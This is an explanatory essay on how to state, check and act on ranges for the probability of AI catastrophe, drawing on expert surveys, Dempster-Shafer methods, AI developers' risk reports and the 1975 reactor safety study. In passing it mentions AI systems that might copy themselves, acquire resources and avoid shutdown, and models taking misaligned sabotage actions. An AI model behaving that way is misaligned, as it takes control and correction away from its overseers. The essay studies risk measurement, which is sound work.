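Dung argues that this is an upper bound, because the analyst may have overlooked other survival stories. His example is a world with many powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and with each other's, so that none of them can take over. If this story also has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of disaster falls to 8.4%. A catch-all category for overlooked stories wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of a story they haven't thought of.

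Suppose the same analyst can think of two routes to disaster that cannot both happen, with probabilities of 2% and 3%. The range is 5% to 16.8%. If the routes could both happen, the lower bound would be only 3%. Dung suggests using each list to check the other, since a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one estimate is wrong.

These bounds allow for overlooked scenarios, but not for errors in the probabilities of the listed ones. If the analyst had given each survival story a 90% chance of failing, the upper bound would have been 66%. If the 2% and 3% are too high, the lower bound may be above the true risk.

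A longer list of scenarios would at least reduce the number that analysts overlook. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then independently estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. They didn't have to judge how likely the attack was, which is much harder than estimating their losses from it.

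## What do ranges taken from expert judgement mean?

When there are no recorded cases to count, analysts usually ask experts, and reports often give the answers as a range. That range could be the spread between the experts' answers, one expert's own uncertainty, or a confidence interval around the panel's average.

Suppose 100 experts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years. Eighty of them say 1% and the other 20 say 96%. The average is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 27%, but no expert gave an answer inside that interval. If 10,000 experts were split in the same way, the interval would shrink to about 19.3% to 20.7%, while the experts' answers would still range from 1% to 96%.

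Neither range shows how sure any single expert is. One expert who answered 1% might think anything from 0.1% to 5% is reasonable, while another might have had no idea and picked 1% because a small number sounded sensible.

### A panel of 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, run in late 2025 with 272 experts on AI risks. One of the risks was AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. On average, the experts put the chance that this would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), assuming that governments and companies took no new measures.

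Saeri and colleagues calculated the interval of 17% to 26% with the bootstrap, so it shows only how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. It does not mean that the risk itself is between 17% and 26%. They describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The interval also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 120 of the 272 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all 120 answered, an interval of that width means their answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. With an average of 21.5%, at least one of them must have answered above 50%. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

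The study asked each expert to express uncertainty only about how severe the harm would be. According to the website of MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" gave it a single probability of 20% and could not indicate whether that figure came from years of work or a guess.

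The experts may also have been picturing different events. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion or did damage on a similar scale in any of eight other categories, such as privacy or democracy. A $100 billion loss is far easier to imagine by 2030 than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

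Bootstrapping can't correct for who took part. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 of them completed the survey. Suppose those 163 had an average answer of 21.5%. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't respond, the average for all 826 could be from 4% to 85%.

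The assumed policies affect the estimates about as much as sampling error does. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" safety measures, their average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, a drop as large as the full width of the interval.

The figures also don't give an overall risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was. Without knowing how the risks overlap, we can conclude from the averages only that this chance is between 21.5% and 100%.

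### Eight weeks of discussion

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether more discussion would narrow the spread between experts. They ran the study for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023, with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts on the subject. The concerned group were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

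An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic initially put the probability at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the median estimate was 0.12% among sceptics and 20% among concerned participants. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

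Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

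The groups agreed more than a reader might conclude from those numbers. Both thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

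The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

Some of the spread may have little to do with AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines forecasts of several kinds of catastrophe by superforecasters and experts. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance of a seemingly unrelated catastrophe at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the third least worried. This suggests that some people give higher estimates for any disaster. The paper argues that the experts are more likely to be too pessimistic than the superforecasters are to be too optimistic, but the correlation alone can't show which group is wrong.

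Small changes of mind may be normal in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

The ends of the range from 0.12% to 20% are the medians of two groups that the researchers chose because they disagreed. The range therefore can't show how common either view is, and individual participants' estimates may lie outside it. The average of the ends is 10%, but their geometric mean, a common way to average numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, is 1.5%. The estimates are also three years older than the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.

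### Belief and Plausibility

Two experts may both answer 25% even though one has strong evidence on each side and the other has almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes asking experts directly about the evidence behind their answers. Its method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Glenn Shafer set out in a 1976 book.

Lohn starts with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to the three unseen sides.

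He writes such a state of evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, N is the weight of evidence against it, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. For the die, where the event is a star instead of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Belief is calculated as if every unseen side were blank, and Plausibility as if every unseen side were a star, like the no-assumption bounds on the session log. An expert's I is itself a judgement, because nobody can count the missing evidence about AI catastrophe the way an analyst can count the sides of a die or the sessions in a log.

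### Combining two experts

Lohn uses two imaginary experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. Suppose they are all evidence against a catastrophe, so that the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying each part of A's triplet by each part of B's gives:

- both for a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
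- both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- in conflict: (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 1 − 0.68, or 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other two numbers by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief and Plausibility are then both 4.2%.

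If the experts admit some ignorance, one expert's evidence also counts where the other has none. The combined weight for a catastrophe is then

C = (C_A × C_B) + (C_A × I_B) + (I_A × C_B),

before any division under Dempster's rule. Lohn gives an example in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. Multiplying C and N by 0.3 and moving the rest to ignorance gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The combined C is 0.0027 + 0.0315 + 0.042, or 0.0762. The weight against is 0.4077 by the same method, the conflict is 0.0261, and the remaining 0.49 is ignorance that both experts share.

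| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| All evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The two experts' stated confidence is the same in every row. Most of the difference comes from how the analyst treats the part of each answer that the expert didn't explain. This is a good argument for Lohn's main recommendation, which is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

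### Problems with the arithmetic

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility can't always be read as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on the probability, because combining conflicting evidence can make that reading wrong. In the table, for example, Dempster's 4.2% is lower than either expert's figure, while the first row starts at 32%, which is higher than both.

The 4.2% is so low because Dempster's rule treats any figure below 50% as evidence against a catastrophe when there is no ignorance. Lohn finds this reasonable if both experts are independently providing such evidence. But suppose both started at 1%, and each then found separate evidence that raised their estimate, one to 15% and the other to 20%. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are

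(0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.4 to 1,

or a probability of about 81%. The same two answers can support 4.2% or 81%, depending on where the experts started.

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If 20 experts each had a Belief of 15% and no evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief would be 1 − 0.85^20, or 96%. If they had all relied on the same three papers, that 96% would be unjustified. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the 30% example, this gives a Belief of 5.2%, between the two experts' 4.5% and 6%.

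Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxes. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, which leaves the tumour with a Belief of 100%. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance.

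Converting a triplet back to a single probability is no easier. Lohn uses the formula C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. For the die it gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. This is the missing-at-random assumption again, because it treats the unseen sides as similar to the seen ones. A different convention splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The table compares the two conventions using triplets from Lohn's brief:

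| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Almost all ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
| Possible sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Possible concerned expert: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

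The 25% in the third row is hard to defend, because C/(C + N) extrapolates from 0.4% of the evidence to the other 99.6%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior, but combining this triplet with an actual 50:50 prior by Dempster's rule gives about 50%.

The last two rows come from Lohn's suggestion that the sceptical and concerned groups might have the same Belief and differ only in the evidence against catastrophe and in how much they think they don't know. That is possible, but the 250-fold gap between their probabilities depends on his formula. If we split ignorance equally, the gap is only twofold and the sceptic's probability rises from 0.1% to 25%, which no sceptic in the study would recognise as their own. Lohn accepts that nobody can recover the triplets without asking the groups more questions.

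In support of the method, Lohn quotes Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and frequent critic of the theory, who wrote in 1990 that Belief and Plausibility offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". But Pearl's paper also argued that the available ways of combining the evidence couldn't make use of that richness, and that beliefs updated by these methods couldn't be a basis for rational decisions.

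Pearl's distinction seems right for AI risk. Asking experts for the evidence on each side takes little effort and could show where they disagree. The combined figures are much less useful because they change so much with the rule used to combine them and the analyst's assumptions. Lohn himself says that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that they may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have less practice with them.

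### Can one person's probability be a range?

People on online forums sometimes object that a range around a personal probability has no clear meaning because a degree of belief, unlike a harm rate, has no true value for the range to contain or miss. On this view, someone torn between 5% and 20% should settle on a number in between.

The objection is fair when people give a range without explaining it, but a range can have a definite meaning. A person might be predicting their own future opinion, for example that after another month of study their estimate will probably be between 5% and 20%. Or they might be showing how their estimate depends on an assumption, such as 5% if governments regulate AI strictly and 20% if they don't. In both cases the person can still have a single probability today.

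Some philosophers go further and say that a person may have no single probability for an event. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. Someone whose probability is 5% to 20% would buy the ticket for up to 5 cents and sell it for 20 cents or more. At prices in between, they could reasonably refuse to do either.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that this kind of range is irrational. Imagine someone whose probability for some claim is 10% to 80%. We offer them two bets, one straight after the other, and tell them about both in advance. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

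At a probability of p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Across the person's range, A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Since either bet could lose money on average, the usual rules for imprecise probabilities allow the person to refuse A and then refuse B, giving up the $5 they would be certain to gain by taking both. Someone with a single probability would never refuse both, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%.

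One reply is that the person should plan for both bets together. Taking both is better than refusing both whatever the probability is, so a sensible plan rules out refusing both. Elga answers that once the person has turned down A, it doesn't affect what they can win or lose on B. If someone who was only ever offered B may refuse it, he sees no reason why someone who has already turned down A can't refuse it too.

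James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends imprecise probabilities on the grounds that evidence is often too thin to justify a single number. If you had to give a single probability of heads, you would say 50% both for a coin you know is fair and for one whose bias you know nothing about, although you know far more about the first.

Defenders of sharp probabilities can reply that the difference appears as evidence comes in. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads is still 50% for the fair coin, but Laplace's rule of succession gives 11/12, or 92%, for the other coin. However, the rule assumes a uniform prior, which implies exactly a 10% chance, before any tosses, that the coin lands heads more than 90% of the time, and someone who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence for that figure either.

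For AI catastrophe, Joyce's concern about thin evidence seems more pressing than the risk of turning down a free $5. Elga's bets do show that anyone who holds a range has to consider linked choices together. But his argument is about one person's beliefs, so it does not count against reporting how far a panel's answers differ, or which rates remain possible under stated assumptions.

### Publishing only one end

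Readers may also treat a lower bound as the estimate. If an analyst writes that the risk is "at least 5%", many people may remember it as 5%. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number before guessing what share of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. If a random number can shift guesses that much, an expert's figure probably can too.

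The same thing could happen with an upper bound. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A newspaper could make catastrophe look remote by printing only the Belief, or almost certain by printing only the Plausibility. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy. Publishing both ends together is safer, though some readers will still take the midpoint as the risk, about 50%.

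## How should a range be written down and checked?

Readers can judge a range only if they know what it measures and which assumptions it rests on. A usable report names the harmful event, how severe it must be to count, the unit of exposure and the period covered. It also describes the data, gives the assumption behind each bound, shows how far each assumption narrows the range and lists what the range leaves out.

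Suppose a company sells an AI agent that works on customers' files. Customers run 200 million sessions a year, and the company has logs for 160 million of them. It audits 2 million logged sessions, chosen at random, and finds no severe harm. Its report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes, corrupts or leaks a customer's data |
| Severity threshold | A loss of at least $100,000 |
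| Exposure | 200 million sessions, 160 million of them logged |
| Period | The 2025 calendar year |
| Data | Random audit of 2 million logged sessions, with no such event found |
| Optimistic bound | 0 events, which requires no assumption |
| Pessimistic bound | 1,680 events, or 8.4 per million sessions, using a 95% upper confidence limit |
| Assumptions behind the pessimistic bound | The detector catches at least half of the events, and unlogged sessions are at most ten times as risky as logged ones |
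| Evidence for the assumptions | The detector caught 120 of 200 planted events. The factor of ten is a guess by the company's security staff |
| Omissions | How far losses exceed $100,000, leaks that leave no trace in the log, and later versions of the agent |

By the rule of three, the audit excludes rates above 1.5 per million logged sessions. If the detector catches half of the events, the limit doubles to 3 per million, or 480 events in the 160 million logged sessions. If the rate were ten times higher in the 40 million unlogged sessions, they would add 1,200 events. The company chose the audited sessions at random, so the limit for the 2025 logs holds even if the events came in bursts. A forecast for 2026 would need further assumptions.

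The report should also show how the pessimistic bound changes as the company adds assumptions:

| Assumptions | Pessimistic bound (events a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 million |
| Detector catches at least half of the events | 40,000,480 |
| Same, and unlogged sessions are at most ten times as risky | 1,680 |
| Same, but unlogged sessions are no riskier than logged ones | 600 |
| Same, and the detector catches every event | 300 |

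The assumption about the detector cuts the bound to about a fifth. The assumption about unlogged sessions then divides the bound by about 24,000, although this assumption has the least evidence. Customers with the most sensitive files may be the most likely to switch logging off. A reader who thinks those customers' sessions could be 100 times as risky can calculate a new bound of 12,480.

The severity threshold needs similar care. The same audit would give the same bound of 1,680 for losses above $1 billion, although the company would almost certainly have heard about even one. When most of a harm's expected damage comes from very large events, those events therefore need a separate entry with its own evidence.

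### Ratings in words

AI developers seldom publish anything this specific. Touzet and colleagues point out that most public risk estimates measure only what a model can do, which is an input to a risk estimate and not a likelihood or a severity. Developers often state their overall conclusions in words.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" of the company's models taking misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Some readers may take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and others 1 in a million.

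A change in the rating is just as hard to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, but readers can't tell from the words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

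The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic also changed a rating in its February report from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models when it wrote the report. An entry for exposure might have revealed this gap sooner, because someone would have had to list every place where people used the models.

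A verbal rating can also hide how little evidence it rests on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines another "very low" rating in the February report, for the risk of a model automating research. Anthropic's models already scored near the maximum on most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Readers also can't multiply verbal ratings to get an overall probability. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's analysis of an Anthropic report, breaks the risk into factors with ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low", and identifies one factor that the report did not mention. Two independent "low" factors give a combined probability of 1% if "low" means 10%, but 0.01% if it means 1%.

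"Cannot rule out" describes only the pessimistic bound. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. That uncertainty was enough to justify a precaution, but it didn't show how likely the danger was.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its likelihood terms as probability ranges. "Unlikely" means a probability of 0% to 33%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%. The panel rates its confidence separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. AI developers could copy this method but would need more categories below 1%, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

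In medicine, the GRADE system rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or patients who differ from those in question. In GRADE, "very low" means that the true effect is probably very different from the estimate, but in an AI risk report it means that the risk is small. A developer could avoid this confusion by stating both the risk and the certainty of the evidence, as in "risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, certainty of evidence very low".

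### How readers react to a range

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only one figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance.

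The researchers then pooled their four online experiments. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Figure with a range | Figure with a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

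The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

These results favour numbers over vague warnings, but they also suggest that readers trust a number less when a report gives only its bounds. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no central figure. They trusted the number about half a point less than people who saw only the central figure, 116,000. When the text gave both the range and the central figure, trust was only 0.1 points lower.

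This supports Manski's suggestion of publishing a working figure alongside the bounds, provided the analyst has a basis for one. The company with the AI agent has no such basis, because its audit provides no evidence that 840 events, the midpoint, is more likely than 10.

Halving or doubling the width of the unemployment range also made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether a range was wide. Someone who sees "0 to 1,680" may therefore need a comparison, such as the number of losses the company considers acceptable. The top of each unemployment range was at most 13 times the bottom, so people might react differently to ranges that span several orders of magnitude.

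### The 1975 reactor safety study

People tend to make their ranges too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 40% of the answers fell outside their ranges.

Large teams of experts can make the same mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years, put the chance of a core melt in an American nuclear power reactor at about 1 in 20,000 per year. Commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team got its much lower figure by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves with estimates of human error.

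The team gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, which makes the range for a core melt 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. According to the summary's comparison with other dangers, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was.

In 1977 the commission appointed a group of outside experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but could not say by how much. The data were thin, and the study team had not properly accounted for failures with a common cause. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked a safety feature that cut the calculated risk of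 one kind of accident tenfold.

They especially criticised how the team had estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor, would all fail. The chance of a single rod failing was about 1 in 10,000. For a lower bound, the team assumed that the rods failed independently, which gives 1 in a trillion. For an upper bound, it assumed a 1% chance that all three would fail if one did, which gives 1 in a million. Its estimate was the geometric mean of the two, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, 500 times higher.

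The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the lower bound absurdly low and saw no justification for treating the truth as midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. When data are this scarce, they preferred to give bounds without a single estimate, test how the bounds change with the method, and carry the uncertainty through to the final result. They also complained that the team had not clearly labelled which numbers came from measurements, models or opinions.

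The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission's staff had counted 659 reactor-years of experience in the US and abroad by the time of the review. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 3% at the study's central estimate, 15% at the top of the range and 0.7% at the bottom. The accident made the bottom of the range hard to believe, though a single accident couldn't refute the central estimate.

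Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable to the nuclear industry. It found that the study's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Budnitz, who had helped review the study, calls its frequencies "more or less right" in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the commission. If so, the study estimated the frequencies better than it estimated their uncertainty.

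### Ranges that are too wide or too convenient

An analyst can avoid the reactor team's mistake by giving a range so wide that no evidence could contradict it, but such a range is useless. The company's range with no assumptions, 0 to 200 million events, is an example.

A very wide range can still exclude the true value. Bartel describes a 1960s attempt to estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. A contractor's figures ran from 1 in 10 quadrillion to 1 in 100 million, a span of eight orders of magnitude, yet regulators considered even the highest figure too low.

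An author can also choose assumptions that give a convenient answer. Suppose the company had promised fewer than 2,000 severe data losses a year. If it assumes that unlogged sessions are up to ten times as risky as logged ones, the bound is 1,680, which is within the promise. If it assumes they are up to 15 times as risky, the bound is 2,280, which exceeds it. The company should therefore choose the factor before it sees the audit results, or let an outsider choose it. It should also state that the promise is no longer assured once the factor exceeds about 12.7, so that readers can judge whether the true factor is below that.

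### Scoring a range

When the outcome becomes known, an interval score can grade a range for both width and accuracy. For a range from l to u, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the range),

where α is the stated chance that the outcome falls outside. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the range misses costs 20 points.

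Suppose three people give 90% ranges for the number of minor data losses that the next audit will find:

| Range | Score if the audit finds 55 | Score if the audit finds 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 220 |
| 20 to 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Over many forecasts, people get the best average score by honestly reporting a range that they believe the outcome has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of falling above. The narrowest range scores best when it contains the outcome but badly when it misses, and a range wide enough never to miss always scores poorly.

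The score doesn't work for an event that may never happen. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, a forecaster who knows this would give a 90% range of zero to zero for the number of catastrophes next year. A forecaster who thought a catastrophe was impossible would give the same range, and both would get a perfect score in about 999 years out of 1,000.

Scoring a range of probabilities is no better. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% to 10%, the outcome is either 0 or 1, and neither is in the range. In every year without a catastrophe, a lower range would score better, whatever the true risk. Optimistic and pessimistic bounds are also given without a stated chance that the true value falls outside them, so there is no α to put in the scoring formula.

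Lewis faced this difficulty with the reactor study. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, the presenter asked whether the study's findings might be right but with no way to measure whether they were, and Lewis replied, "That's exactly right."

An outsider can still test parts of a range. In the data-loss example, an auditor could plant new events to see how many the detector catches, or ask customers who switched logging off for permission to inspect some of their sessions. Those inspections would not settle the factor of ten, because customers who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse. The auditor could also score the company's forecasts of minor losses. A good record would show that its staff give sensible ranges for common events, but not necessarily for severe losses, which may have different causes.

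The auditor should also be able to repeat the calculation, which takes little time if the report states every input. Lewis and colleagues found the reactor study "inscrutable" and had great difficulty following any calculation through it, even though they had a year.

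## How can a decision be made from a range?

People who have to decide on a precaution rarely need the exact probability of harm. They need to know whether it is above or below the break-even probability, at which the precaution costs exactly as much as it saves on average:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × size of the loss).

A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and removes 90% of the risk of a $100 billion loss breaks even at a yearly probability of $50 million ÷ $90 billion, or about 0.056% (1 in 1,800). If the estimated range is 0.1% to 5%, the safeguard is worth buying at both ends, so nobody has to settle the fifty-fold disagreement before deciding. If the range is 0.0001% to 0.01%, it isn't worth buying at either end.

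Groups that can't agree on a probability may still agree on a precaution. In a study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics ended with a median estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned participants with 20%. Suppose such a catastrophe counts as a loss of $100 trillion, and a programme costing $100 million a year would remove a tenth of the risk. Over 77 years the programme would cost $7.7 billion. Ignoring interest, it would save $12 billion on average by the sceptics' estimate and $2 trillion by the other group's, so both should support it. It would be harder to show that the programme removes a tenth of the risk.

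### When the bounds are on opposite sides

Now suppose the yearly probability of the $100 billion loss is between 0.001% and 1%. The safeguard is well worth its cost if the probability is 1%, but not if it is 0.001%.

Manski recommends first discarding any dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A rival safeguard that costs $60 million and removes 80% of the risk would go at this stage. The two remaining options each win at one end of the range:

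| Option | Expected yearly cost at 0.001% | Expected yearly cost at 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $1 million | $1 billion | $850 million |
| Safeguard | $50.1 million | $150 million | $49.1 million |

According to Manski, there is no optimal way to choose between undominated options, only several reasonable ones.

The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which here is the safeguard, at $150 million compared with $1 billion. The rule suits someone who could not survive the worst case, and it requires no view on which part of the range is more likely. But because it ignores everything except the worst case, it would justify paying up to $900 million a year for the safeguard even if most of the evidence pointed to 0.001%, where the safeguard prevents an average loss of only $900,000 a year. The worst case is also set by the pessimistic bound,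 which may rest on a guess like the security staff's factor of ten.

The table compares expected costs at each probability, which affects the decision. If the company compared outcomes instead, it would reject the safeguard under maximin. The safeguard sometimes fails, and the company would still have paid for it, so the worst outcome would cost $100.05 billion with the safeguard and $100 billion without it.

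Minimax regret, the rule Manski has mostly used, considers how much more each option costs than the best one available at the same probability. This difference is the option's regret. At 1%, going without the safeguard costs $850 million more than having it. At 0.001%, having it costs $49.1 million more than going without. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smaller, which is again the safeguard. It takes both possible mistakes into account, and would justify paying at most about $450 million a year for the safeguard, half as much as maximin.

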